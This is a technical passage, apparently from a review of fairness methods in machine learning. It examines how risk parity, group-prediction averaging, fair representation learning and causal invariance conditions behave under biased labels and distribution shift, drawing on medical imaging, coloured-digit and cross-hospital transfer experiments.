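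Let $e_{\text{maj}}$ and $e_{\text{min}}$ be the error rates of ordinary training in the majority and the minority, with $e_{\text{min}}$ the larger, and let $e_{\text{fair}}$ be the shared error rate of the best model under risk parity. The constraint makes the overall error rate in the target worse if the majority's share there is greater than

$$\frac{e_{\text{min}} - e_{\text{fair}}}{e_{\text{min}} - e_{\text{maj}}}$$

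For example, a model trained without the constraint might make errors for 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, while the constrained model makes errors for 18% of each. The threshold is then a majority share of 60%. Risk parity raises the overall error rate from 14% to 18% if the majority makes up 80% of the target population, but lowers it from 20% to 18% if the groups are equally large.

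If the best model for the target population satisfies risk parity, training under that constraint finds it, however badly the training data misrepresent the groups' sizes. A model with the same error rate in every group has that same error rate overall, whatever the mix of groups. Models that satisfy the constraint therefore rank in the same order in the training and target populations.

The same reasoning applies to a constraint that equalises groups' losses separately for each label, as equalised odds does. A model's overall loss then depends only on how common each label is, so the mix of groups within each label can change by any amount without affecting it, as long as the labels' overall frequencies stay the same.

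That condition fails in the example with the missing ill people, because 40% of the people in the archive are ill, compared with 50% of the population. Maity and colleagues give a more general theorem that splits the difference between the two populations into two parts. The fairness constraint cancels the first part, whatever its size, but the second must be small enough not to change which model is best. If the second part is too large, a constraint can do harm even though the best model for the target population satisfies that constraint.

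They tested the idea on the COMPAS records by training a model on a random 70% and resampling the rest so that four groups, defined by race and gender, were equally large. Enforcing equalised odds raised accuracy on this balanced test set from 63.4% to 65.2%. On a test set like the training data, it lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 66.0%. These differences are similar in size to the variation between random splits, about one percentage point, though they are averages over 100 splits. The test treated the recorded outcomes as correct, so it shows that the constraint can compensate for the wrong mix of groups, but not whether it can compensate for wrong labels.

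### Averaging out a direct effect

Risk parity does not help if the labels themselves are discriminatory. In *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019) propose a method for this case. They assume that a fair decision would be $f(x)$ plus random noise, and that discrimination adds an amount $h(a)$ that depends only on the person's group.

Leaving group membership out of the model does not necessarily remove the bias. Suppose a fair lender would charge everyone 5% interest, but the lender in the records charged group 1 two percentage points more. The groups are the same size, and group 1 makes up 90% of one district and 10% of another. A model that sees the district but not the group learns to charge 6.8% in the first district and 5.2% in the second, because the district is a proxy for the group.

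Their method first trains a model on every feature, including group membership. In this example, the model learns 5% for group 0, 7% for group 1 and no effect of district. For each new applicant, the method then calculates a prediction for every possible group and averages these predictions, using the same weights for everyone. The weights are chosen to best fit the training data. Here they are equal, so everyone pays 6%.

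The result has no group or district effect, but it is one point too high. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable model, their method recovers $f(x)$ up to a constant. No method could learn that constant from the records, because a lender who overcharged group 1 by two points and one who undercharged group 0 by two points could have identical records.

The clinic's bias is multiplicative, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. With equal groups, averaging again puts the cut-off at a true risk of 57%. If the clinic knew that group 0's labels were correct, it could put all the weight on group 0's predictions and recover $p$. The method can't show which group's labels are correct, because it chooses the weights by how well they fit the biased labels.

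Grabowicz and colleagues also tested it on photographs of celebrities, training a network to recognise blond hair. They changed the training labels of half of the blond men to "not blond", and encoded each person's gender as coloured marks at the edge of the picture. For new pictures, they averaged the network's predictions for the two kinds of mark.

With averaging, the loss on the correct labels came close to that of a network trained on correct labels. A network trained without the marks did much worse, especially on blond men, which is consistent with it having used hair and face shape as proxies for gender. A common method for enforcing equalised odds had the highest loss, although it had the smallest difference between men and women in how often it predicted blond hair. These results are good evidence that averaging can work when bias isn't purely additive, but they come from a case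 where the target should ignore gender.

### Why fair representations are futile without a shift

Fair representation learning imposes a stronger constraint than equal predictions. It trains a network to make its internal features, the representation $R$, independent of group membership $A$. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that fair representation learning can't improve an ideal model if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. They also trained 660 models to test the approach.

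Write $I(U;V)$ for the mutual information between two variables, which is zero exactly when they are independent. They define two desirable properties:

- A fair representation is **effective** if it removes group information that ordinary training would use, so that $I(A;R_{\text{ERM}}) > I(A;R) = 0$ in the training data.
- It is **harmless** if it keeps all the information that the inputs contain about the label, so that $I(Y;R) = I(Y;X)$ in the test data.

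They prove that no representation can be both effective and harmless if the training and test data have the same distribution. The proof relies on a lemma that ordinary training produces a representation independent of $A$ if and only if the training data meet the no-bias criterion, $Y \perp X_A \mid X_Z$. An effective representation therefore requires training data that violate the criterion. They also argue that a harmless one requires test data that satisfy it, and one distribution can't both violate and satisfy the criterion.

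The lemma isn't true in general. The last step of its proof assumes that the disease features $X_Z$ are independent of $A$, which is wrong when the disease is more common in one group. Suppose $X_Z$ shows exactly who is ill, every label is correct, and 40% of one group and 10% of the other are ill. Once $X_Z$ is known, $X_A$ adds no information about who is ill, so the data meet the criterion, and ordinary training uses $X_Z$ alone. $X_Z$ indicates illness four times as often in one group as in the other, so the representation contains information about the group.

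Another lemma, that a fair representation can depend only on $X_Z$, also has exceptions. For example, if $X_A = A$, and $X_A$ and $X_Z$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, then a representation that records whether exactly one of them is 1 depends on both but is independent of $A$.

The theorem still holds, because a shorter proof, which is not in the paper, needs neither lemma. In this proof, "what ordinary training would use" means the minimal sufficient representation, the smallest one that preserves all the information about $Y$. For a yes-or-no label, this is the ideal score, $M = P(Y=1 \mid X)$.

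1. Because $R$ is computed from $X$, the chain rule gives $I(Y;X) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;X \mid R)$.
2. If $R$ is harmless, the last term is zero. Then $P(Y=1 \mid X) = P(Y=1 \mid R)$, so $M$ is a function of $R$.
3. If $R$ is independent of $A$, every function of $R$ is too, including $M$.
4. Ordinary training would therefore have used no group information, so $R$ is not effective.

The same steps work if the constraint is independence within each label, $R \perp A \mid Y$. In either case, the constraint avoids reducing performance only if the ideal score already satisfies it.

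A fairness constraint can make a model much less accurate. In the example with 40% and 10% prevalence, a model trained without the constraint makes no errors. A model with a fair representation must flag the same share of each group. If the groups are equally large, its error rate is at least 15%, because flagging any share between 10% and 40% means missing ill people in the higher-prevalence group, flagging healthy people in the other, or both.

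In practice, a trained model can keep group information that it doesn't need, and a fair representation could then remove that information without making predictions worse. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that removing it might help models with too little training data, but doubt that it matters much for large models trained on large datasets.

### Which independence to require

The theorem does not settle whether fair representations help when the target differs from the training data. Suppose the target in the same example has 25% prevalence in both groups. Ordinary training still makes no errors there, because who is ill can still be read from $X_Z$. The model forced to flag equal shares of each group in the archive has an error rate between 9% and 13%. Independence from the group, $f(X) \perp A$, is the wrong requirement even though the prevalence disparity is unfair. A perfect classifier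 violates it in the archive but satisfies independence within each label, $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show how the right condition follows from the causal diagram. They want predictions that would stay the same if $A$ were different and everything else that $A$ doesn't affect stayed fixed. Such predictions can use only the part of the input that $A$ doesn't affect, called $X_0$ here, and d-separation shows when $X_0$ is independent of $A$:

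- If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes a scan, the path is $X_0 \leftarrow Y \leftrightarrow A$, where the double arrow stands for a non-causal association. Conditioning on $Y$ blocks it, so the condition is $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$.
- If the inputs cause the label, and a hidden variable $U$ affects both $Y$ and $A$, the path is $X_0 \to Y \leftarrow U \to A$. The label is a collider, so the path is closed unless one conditions on $Y$. The condition is $f(X) \perp A$.
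- If the inputs cause the label, and $Y$ and $A$ both affect who enters the data, the path is $X_0 \to Y \to I \leftarrow A$. It is open because $I$ is fixed, and conditioning on $Y$ closes it. The condition is again $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$, provided that $A$ has no other route to the label.

They impose a condition by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty measures how far apart the two groups' score distributions are, either overall or separately for each label. They warn that the wrong penalty may fail to produce invariant predictions or discard useful information. Even the right penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, because a model can satisfy the condition in the data and still depend on $A$.

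For example, suppose readers mark a product review as helpful if it is well written or about a book. Half of all reviews are well written, and reviews are positive if and only if they are about books. The predictions of a model that uses only writing quality are then independent of whether a review is positive. But among helpful reviews, all the negative ones are well written, compared with only half of the positive ones. Applying the penalty separately for each label would therefore penalize a model that does exactly what its developer wants.

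Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, show that when the label causes the inputs, independence within each label also gives a model the same average loss across populations that differ in how group and label are associated. The overall frequency of each label has to stay the same, as in Maity and colleagues' result for equalised odds, and the explanation is also the same. Makar and D'Amour also find that algorithms designed to keep the loss stable produce models that approximately satisfy the fairness condition, so developers can borrow methods from research on either fairness or robustness.

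These results concern correct labels. For a dataset with a hidden true condition $Z$, the same use of d-separation gives a different answer for each kind of disparity:

| Disparity in the archive | Path between $X_Z$ and $A$ | What holds for a model that uses only $X_Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, with correct labels | $X_Z \leftarrow Z \leftarrow A$, with $Y = Z$ | $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$, which is equalised odds |
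| Annotation, with equal prevalence | $X_Z \leftarrow Z \to Y \leftarrow A$ | $f(X) \perp A$, which is demographic parity |
| Presentation | $X_Z \leftarrow A$ | Neither, in general |

This explains the pattern in Blum and Stangl's examples. Missing ill people create a prevalence disparity, so equalised odds keeps the right rule and demographic parity excludes it. Missed diagnoses create an annotation disparity, which reverses the result. Equal opportunity can keep the right rule in both cases because it depends only on recorded positives, all of whom are actually ill in Blum and Stangl's model. If doctors also recorded some healthy people in group 1 as ill, the recorded positives would no longer be a representative sample of the ill, and equal opportunity could exclude the right rule too.

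Even the right condition doesn't correct the scores. If the clinic trains with squared error under demographic parity, and the groups are equally large, the best scores are 52.5% for people with the shadow and 35% for people without it. These scores give the right yes-or-no answers, but the true risks are 60% and 40%.

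## Experiments that inject a known bias

Most of the results so far describe ideal learners. To see how each kind of disparity affects an ordinary neural network, researchers can inject a bias into a dataset. They treat the dataset's labels as correct and damage one group's training data in a way they choose. They then train some models on the damaged data and others on the original, and test them all on undamaged data, which represents the unbiased population.

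Researchers who inject a bias themselves know both its mechanism and the right answers, which the clinic can't get from its archive. The clinic could run such an experiment by starting from verified diagnoses, erasing a quarter of group 1's positive diagnoses and measuring the harm. Parikh and colleagues did something similar when they shrank the outlines of women's faces.

### Whether the network can recognise the group

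Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, studied how the harm from mislabelling depends on **subgroup separability**, which is how accurately a classifier can predict a patient's group from the image. They used five public medical image datasets and divided the patients by sex, age, race or skin type, giving eleven dataset-attribute pairs. For each pair, they trained a network to predict the group and measured its AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

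| Dataset | Group 0 and group 1 | Separability (AUC) | Share of group 1 labelled ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (420 retina images) | Men, women | 0.642 | 19.0% |
| HAM10000 (9,958 skin images) | Men, women | 0.723 | 11.6% |
| HAM10000 | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.803 | 26.9% |
| PAPILA | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.812 | 30.4% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (16,012 skin images) | Lighter skin, darker skin | 0.891 | 10.3% |
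| CheXpert (127,118 chest X-rays) | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.920 | 94.2% |
| MIMIC (183,207 chest X-rays) | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.930 | 74.9% |
| CheXpert | White, non-white | 0.936 | 90.5% |
| MIMIC | White, non-white | 0.951 | 62.7% |
| CheXpert | Men, women | 0.980 | 91.2% |
| MIMIC | Men, women | 0.986 | 67.1% |

The researchers then changed the labels of a random 25% of the ill people in group 1 to "healthy". For each pair, they trained ten networks on the changed labels and ten on the originals, and tested all twenty on unaltered data.

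Where separability was below 0.9, the mislabelling caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above 0.9, the networks became less accurate for group 1, and the loss grew as separability rose. Accuracy for group 0 mostly did not fall, except in MIMIC divided by sex, where it fell significantly for men. Jones and colleagues think the network had learned a separate rule for each sex, so it had fewer images to learn the rule for men.

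This agrees with the earlier calculation for missed diagnoses, in which hiding the group reduced the harm and spread it across both groups. An auditor who compares the groups' error rates will therefore see no gap when the network can't recognise the group.

A second test looked at what the networks had learned. Jones and colleagues froze each disease classifier and retrained only its last layer to predict the patient's group. Among networks trained on the changed labels, those whose images revealed more about the group had also kept more information about it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant association of this kind. Since the images were the same, this is good evidence that the mislabelling gave the networks a reason to use group features. (Some of the groups also differ in prevalence, which should have given even the second set of networks some reason to use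 them.)

The evidence that separability determines the size of the loss is weaker, because other things also change down the table. Every pair with separability above 0.9 comes from a large collection of chest X-rays in which most of group 1 is ill, while every pair below 0.9 comes from a much smaller collection in which most of group 1 is healthy. Mislabelling a quarter of the ill therefore corrupted 16% to 24% of group 1's labels in the X-ray collections, but only 3% to 8% in the others. So accuracy could fall further in the X-ray collections even if separability made no difference.

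Jones and colleagues also varied the share of mislabelled cases, and the ranking of the datasets stayed mostly the same. This doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the same datasets would rank worst under either. A cleaner experiment would use one set of images and labels and vary only how visibly each image was marked with the patient's group.

### What fair representations did under each bias

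Jones and colleagues reused the eleven pairs in 2025 to test fair representation learning, which they also proved is futile when training and test data have the same distribution. They compared ordinary training with a popular adversarial method from *Learning Not to Learn* (2018). One part of the network turns the image into features, and another predicts the disease from them. A third part, the adversary, predicts the group from the same features. Training improves the adversary's predictions while adjusting the features to make the group harder to predict, so the features should end up useful for predicting the disease but not the group.

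They also tested a version that only requires the features to be independent of the group among people with the same label. With three methods, eleven pairs, four versions of each dataset and five random seeds, they trained 660 models in all. One version of each dataset was the original. In the other three, they altered half of group 1's ill patients and left group 0 alone:

| Disparity | What happened to half of group 1's ill patients in training |
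|---|---|
| Presentation | Their images became less sharp |
| Prevalence | They disappeared from the dataset |
| Annotation | Their labels changed to "healthy" |

When the training and test data both came from the original dataset, the adversarial method never clearly beat ordinary training for either group. It did worst where separability was low, with a drop of up to about 20 percentage points in the published chart.

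Under the injected biases, the method helped mainly with presentation disparities, and only when separability was high. In those cases it raised group 1's accuracy by a few points at most. In other cases it usually did harm, and the charts show losses of up to about 10 points for presentation disparities and about 30 points for each of the other two biases. The second version of the method showed the same pattern.

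To measure the link with separability, Jones and colleagues averaged the three biases and used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every possible pair of results:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Eleven results make 55 pairs. For group 0, $\tau$ was 0.600, which means that in 44 of the 55 pairs the adversarial method did better relative to ordinary training in the more separable case. For group 1, $\tau$ was 0.564, or 43 pairs. In the second version, $\tau$ was 0.673 for group 0 and 0.600 for group 1. All four associations were statistically significant.

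Their explanation is that when group membership is hard to read from an image, the features that reveal it overlap with those that reveal the disease, so removing one damages the other. That is plausible, but the cases where group membership is easy to read again all come from the same X-ray collections. The study also used nearly the same training settings for every dataset, and an adversary strong enough for 183,207 X-rays may be too strong for a network trained on 420 retina images. The eleven results come from only five datasets, so they aren't independent, and the significance tests probably overstate the certainty.

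#### The wrong way round

These results are the opposite of what Jones and colleagues expected in their 2023 essay on dataset bias. They suggested that fair representations might work for unfair prevalence disparities, because adversarial methods had shown promise on benchmarks with such disparities. They were more doubtful about presentation disparities.

The way the study created each bias explains part of the reversal. In the presentation experiment, the study blurred only the images of ill people in group 1, so blur in the training data always meant disease. An ordinary network could learn this shortcut, which was absent from the test data. Because blur also revealed the group, a method that removes group information would tend to remove the shortcut too. A real presentation disparity, such as scanning one group at a later stage of disease, changes the signs of the disease. The success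 with blurred images is therefore weak evidence that fair representations would help with real presentation disparities.

The bias injected in the prevalence experiment did little damage. Removing half of group 1's ill patients halves the odds of disease, so an ideal ordinary model with a cut-off at one half goes wrong only for people whose true risk is between 50% and 67%. Reweighting would correct those errors without removing any information from the features.

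The annotation result is harder to explain, because fair representations should in theory help women a lot, yet the study found little benefit. In CheXpert, men and women are labelled ill almost equally often, and the network can easily tell them apart. Once half of the ill women have the wrong label, an ideal model that can use sex would flag no women, while one that can't would still flag the clear cases because the men's labels are right.

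One possible reason is that the adversarial method didn't remove the information about group. Jones and colleagues chose settings under which the adversary predicted the group no better than by always guessing the larger one, but the features might still contain information that the adversary failed to find. In an experiment on photographs described below, a new classifier could still recover the group 78% of the time from features that were supposed to no longer reveal it. The 660 models are good evidence of what these methods do in practice, but they don't show how well a group-independent model would perform.

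### Coloured digits and grey photographs

Earlier experiments on simpler pictures had given contradictory results. The successes came from coloured versions of MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits. *Learning Not to Learn* assigned each digit an average colour and coloured the training pictures with random variations around it. In the test pictures, the colour was unrelated to the digit, so a network that had learned to recognise colours instead of shapes would fail.

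The adversarial method did about as well on these pictures as a network trained and tested on grey digits. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) reports these results and proposes another method, which estimates how much information the features carry about colour and penalises it. This method did better than the adversarial one, with 86.4% accuracy under the strongest colour bias and 98.2% under the weakest.

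*EnD* (2021) describes a similar test that colours the background instead of the digit. Its method penalises similar features in pictures with the same colour and rewards similar features in pictures of the same digit in different colours.

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) presents the main counterexample, CIFAR-S, a dataset built from 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. For five of the classes, 95% of the training pictures were in colour, and for the other five, 95% were grey. The test set contained every picture in both colour and grey. Two adversarial methods did worse than ordinary training.

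| Test | Ordinary training | Method that suppresses colour information |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, strongest bias | 47.6% | 81.8% (adversarial) |
| Coloured digits, weakest bias | 87.0% | 95.5% (adversarial) |
| Coloured backgrounds, colour matches digit 99.9% of the time | 10.4% | 52.3% (*EnD*) |
| Coloured backgrounds, colour matches digit 99% of the time | 89.1% | 96.0% (*EnD*) |
| CIFAR-S | 88.5% | 83.8% and 84.1% (adversarial) |

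Separability can't explain the difference. In CIFAR-S, a simple classifier could tell colour from grey images with 99% accuracy using an ordinary network's features, but adversarial training still failed.

Jones and colleagues proposed that turning a photograph grey also changes how the object looks, which adds a presentation disparity. That explanation alone fits poorly with the 2025 results, in which the adversarial method did best on presentation disparities. But there is direct support for their more specific point, that the method can't separate the colour from the object. Wang and colleagues trained a network only on colour photographs, so colour couldn't help it choose between classes. A simple classifier could still use that network's features to tell colour pictures from grey ones with 82% accuracy. Features that are good for recognising objects apparently carry this information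 anyway, and suppressing it makes the classes harder to distinguish.

A digit's colour has nothing to do with its shape, so a network can discard colour without losing information about shape. In the face experiment in *Learning Not to Learn*, the training pictures showed only young women and older men. A network trained in the ordinary way identified gender correctly in 59.9% of pictures of older women and young men. The adversarial method raised this to 68.0%, a much smaller gain than with the digits. The paper's explanation is that age and gender affect some of the same facial features, so removing information about age also removes some information about gender.

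The strength of the bias also matters. All these tests involve prevalence disparities, meaning that the mix of classes differs between groups, but the size of the difference varies widely. With the strongest background bias, the colour alone gives away the digit 99.9% of the time. In CIFAR-S, seeing that a picture is in colour multiplies the odds of a mostly-colour class over a mostly-grey one by 19. In the medical prevalence experiment, the group changes the odds by a factor of only 2. Ordinary training has the most room for improvement when a shortcut is nearly perfect. When it isn't, a remedy can easily do more harm than the bias. Even with coloured backgrounds, three of the rival methods in *EnD* did worse than ordinary training once the colour matched the digit 99% of the time rather than 99.9%, and one of them scored 24.7%.

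The gains on coloured backgrounds came mainly from rewarding similarity between pictures of the same digit in different colours. When the colour matched the digit 99.7% of the time, ordinary training scored 33.4%, and adding this reward raised the score to 75.4%. Penalising similarity between pictures of the same colour, to remove colour information, raised it only to 45.7%. Using both raised it to 83.7%. The reward relies on the few training pictures whose colour doesn't match the digit, so it can't work if there are none.

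#### Correcting the bias without hiding the group

Wang and colleagues also tried methods that use the group explicitly. They trained a network to recognise all twenty combinations of class and colour, then divided each score by how often that combination had occurred in training. This is the prevalence correction from Bayes' rule, applied to ten classes instead of one disease. The correction raised accuracy from 88.5% to 90.3%. They knew the class frequencies in the target because they had built the test.

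Another method did better, at 92.0%. It used one shared set of features with two classifiers on top, one trained on colour pictures and the other on grey ones, and added their scores for each new picture. The bias still reduced accuracy. A network trained only on grey pictures scored 93.0% on colour ones, and one trained only on colour pictures scored 95.1%.

The methods came in a similar order on a large collection of celebrity photographs, where features such as smiling occur more often with one gender. This association was already in the data, and Wang and colleagues removed it from the test by weighting men and women equally for each feature. Average precision, a measure of ranking quality, was 74.7% for ordinary training, 71.9% for adversarial training and 76.3% for the separate classifiers. Showing the network rare combinations more often gave the highest score, 77.6%. The same remedy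 had gained only 0.6 points on CIFAR-S, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training in a variant of CIFAR-S where the two groups of pictures came from different collections. Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to the few rare examples, which the network saw repeatedly.

### What an injected bias leaves out

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some of their "clean" datasets may already contain underdiagnosis, though they expect it to matter less than the bias they added. Suppose doctors had already missed a tenth of group 1's cases. Mislabelling a quarter of the remaining positives would leave 32.5% of the group's truly ill patients recorded as healthy, not 25%. The test labels would contain the original errors too, so a model that called those patients healthy would be scored as correct. The experiment could therefore understate the total harm from the original and added errors.

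The injected errors are also simpler than real ones. In the separability study, every ill person in group 1 had the same chance of a wrong label, whereas real misses may fall mainly on faint cases. Suppose two groups are equally large, the network can't tell them apart, and some patients in each have a true risk of 60%. If doctors miss a quarter of group 1's cases at random, these patients have a recorded risk of 52.5% across both groups, and an ideal model still flags them. If the same number of errors all fall on the faint half of the cases, patients with faint scans and a true risk of 60% have a recorded risk of 45%, and the model misses them in both groups. Low separability may therefore offer less protection in a real archive than it did in the experiment.

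Each medical experiment also injected one bias at a time, but an archive can combine several. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined how much conclusions about fairness depend on the assumed causal structure, using tables of personal records instead of images. They inferred a causal diagram from a dataset, generated artificial data from that diagram and from slightly different ones, and checked whether common advice about fairness held in each version.

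The main example uses the Adult income dataset and two diagrams, one with an arrow from gender to occupation and the other with that arrow reversed. In data from the first diagram, leaving out certain inputs other than gender widened the gap in true positive rates by up to 0.15, while leaving out others narrowed it by up to 0.13. In data from the second diagram, leaving out inputs narrowed the gap every time. Across six tasks, two standard methods for adjusting a trained model's decisions also gave inconsistent results in most cases.

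This contrast is a reason not to generalise from one injected mechanism. But the two diagrams for the Adult data imply the same independences, so the data alone can't distinguish between them. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the linear models that Monjezi and colleagues used to generate the artificial records. They also measured fairness within each artificial dataset, which doesn't show whether a practice would help in a population free of the bias.

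The experiments also cover a narrow range of models. Both medical studies used ResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer image network, and the digit experiments mostly used networks with only a few layers. A large model already trained on millions of other images might pick up an injected shortcut more slowly, or recognise a patient's group more easily, but these experiments can't show which.

Jones and colleagues point out that more realistic tests are rare because such tests need biased data for training and unbiased data for testing, and anybody who had the unbiased data could train on those instead. The exception is a small unbiased sample, such as a few hundred retested patients, which could be enough to test an image classifier but not to train one.

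## Models moved between real populations

Experiments that inject bias into data have a clean test set, but the shift between training and test data is artificial. To study a real shift, researchers train a model in one hospital, country or state and test it in another. The second population's records may also reflect unfair treatment, so researchers can't assume it is unbiased.

The clinic's faint shadow shows how much this matters. Among group 1 patients with the shadow, 60% are ill, but ordinary training gives them a score of 0.45. A corrected model gives them 0.60. Suppose a researcher tests both models on the records of a second clinic with similar patients:

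| Group 1 cases that doctors miss at the second clinic | Share recorded as ill there | The score of 0.45 looks | The score of 0.60 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | Correct | 15 points too high |
| 10% | 54% | 9 points too low | 6 points too high |
| None | 60% | 15 points too low | Correct |

Only the last row tests removing the bias. In the first row, the biased model appears to transfer perfectly because both clinics make the same mistake. Studies of real transfers rarely show which row applies, so they are much better evidence about moving models between populations than about removing unfairness.

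### Finding which mechanisms changed

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to recognise skin conditions from photographs and the patient's age and sex. The training cases came from an online dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states, and the test cases came from Colombia. The model chose among 26 common conditions and a category for everything else, and its answer counted as correct if the right condition was among its top three choices.

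On held-out US cases, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, so an auditor could reasonably have called the model fair. In Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points, between adults under 30 (82% accuracy) and those 65 and over (69%). The largest gap between skin types hardly changed, at 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, but neither dataset had many patients with the darkest skin.

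To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a simple diagram in which age and sex ($A$) affect both the skin condition ($Y$) and the photograph ($X$), and the condition also affects the photograph. For each variable $U$, they then tested whether a selection node $S$ should point to it. No arrow is needed if

$$P(U \mid \text{causes of } U, S=0) = P(U \mid \text{causes of } U, S=1)$$

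Comparing the two countries' overall rates would not answer this, because the rates can differ through age alone. Say a condition affects 5% of younger and 20% of older patients in both countries. If half of the US patients and 70% of the Colombian patients are older, the overall rates are 12.5% in the US and 15.5% in Colombia. If both age groups get equal weight, the rate is 12.5% in both countries, so there is no reason to draw an arrow from $S$ to the condition. If 30% of older Colombians had the condition, the weighted rates would be 12.5% in the US and 17.5% in Colombia, and the arrow would be needed.

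The test does the same with any number of causes:

1. Train a classifier to guess, from the causes of $U$ alone, which population a case belongs to.
2. Use its output to weight each case by $1/P(\text{causes} \mid S=s)$, so that combinations of causes that are rare in a population count for more.
3. Compare the weighted averages of $U$ in the two populations, and repeat this on many random resamples of the data.

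Averaging the pixels of photographs would be useless, so for $X$ they compared the outputs of a classifier trained to recognise the conditions.

The method passed some checks. When Schrouff and colleagues compared random parts of the US data with each other, it raised false alarms in 2% to 8.5% of runs, close to the intended 5%. When they removed some of the younger acne patients from one half of a comparison, it detected the changes in age and in acne and found no change in the photographs.

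Between the US and Colombia, it found arrows from $S$ to all three parts of the diagram. Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US. Three of the 27 categories differed in frequency even after weighting for age and sex. The photographs also differed; for instance, among older women with a common benign growth, a typical Colombian case had five pictures and a typical US case had three. Schrouff and colleagues call a change in several mechanisms at once a compound shift.

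Schrouff and colleagues point out that the arrow into $Y$ can mean either that a condition is more common in one place or that doctors there label it differently. The test can't distinguish the two, so the clinic couldn't use it to determine whether a difference in its records came from disease or from missed diagnoses. Failing to find an arrow is also weak evidence that none exists, because the test compares only averages and may miss a change in a small sample. Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the test to spot likely trouble, not to certify that a mechanism is stable.

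### Why repairs for a single shift failed

Their other example came from one Boston hospital. A model used the first 24 hours of intensive care records to predict whether a patient would stay for more than three days. They trained it on general medical and surgical units and tested it on two heart units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 had worse predictions than others in the general units and better ones in the heart units.

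The tests detected direct effects of the type of unit on patients' ages, sexes, existing illnesses and treatments, but not on their test results or length of stay. The likely explanation is that the model didn't include the reason for admission, which influences nearly everything else.

Schrouff and colleagues then tried a standard repair, which adjusts a trained model's predictions so that the age groups have equal error rates. In the general units, the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the heart units, the gap rose to 11.4 points, and the violation of equalised odds rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The adjustment had balanced the age groups' error rates for the general units' mix of illnesses and treatments, and the heart units had a different mix. Repairs made at the source are sure to carry over mainly when only the sizes of the groups change, because everything within each group then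 stays the same.

Methods designed for a shift did not fit these cases either. Singh and colleagues' feature selection returns no inputs when $S$ points to the outcome, as $S$ did in dermatology. It also found no usable inputs in the intensive care diagram. The prevalence correction of Lipton and colleagues requires a condition to look the same in both populations, but the photographs had changed. Each method handles a change in one mechanism and requires the others to stay fixed.

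A modest but sound approach is to collect some data early from the places where the model will be used, and to run the tests before choosing a remedy.

### Chest X-rays from six collections

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models covered four diagnostic tasks and six training methods, some designed to reduce unfairness. The researchers mainly measured the gap between two groups in how often a model missed illness.

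In Boston, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 20 points, and several of the special methods closed it while ranking patients about as well as before. However, for recognising a healthy scan, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

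Models that ranked patients well in Boston also tended to do so elsewhere, but their fairness was far less predictable. For each of 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps in the other collections. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. It was negative in five cases and weakly positive in three more. So in half of the cases, choosing the fairest model in Boston did little to help the other hospitals or made things worse for them.

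A simple piece of accounting shows which group suffers from a move:

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + (\text{change for one group} - \text{change for the other})$$

Yang and colleagues applied the formula to a model that moved from a California collection to the Boston one. The gap between women and men in missed illness grew from almost nothing to about 3 points, because missed illness rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 among men. A remedy should therefore concentrate on what changed for women. Neither the formula nor their statistical tests identify the cause. The tests compared the frequency of disease and the mix of images within each group without weighting for causes, and the mix of images changes when a disease becomes more common, even if the disease looks the same.

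#### Choosing a model without seeing the new hospital

Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer should choose a model for a hospital that has supplied no data. They considered only models that ranked patients nearly as well as the best ordinary model. Across 42 combinations of external collection, task and attribute, gaps in the external data were smaller when they chose the model whose internal features revealed least about the patient's group than when they chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston. An adversarial method had the smallest gaps on average.

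This result seems to conflict with the study of 660 models by Jones and colleagues, in which an adversarial method usually did harm. But that study measured accuracy within each group, while Yang and colleagues measured the difference between groups. That difference also shrinks if predictions get worse for the better-served group, a problem called "leveling down" that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is a reason to check how much a model's features reveal about group membership, but not to assume that hiding this information helps patients.

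The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The comparison of selection rules has a reported p-value of about $10^{-93}$, but no rank test on two sets of 42 results could produce a value that small. The test was probably run on the 1,000 random resamples of those results, and drawing more resamples can make such a p-value as small as one likes.

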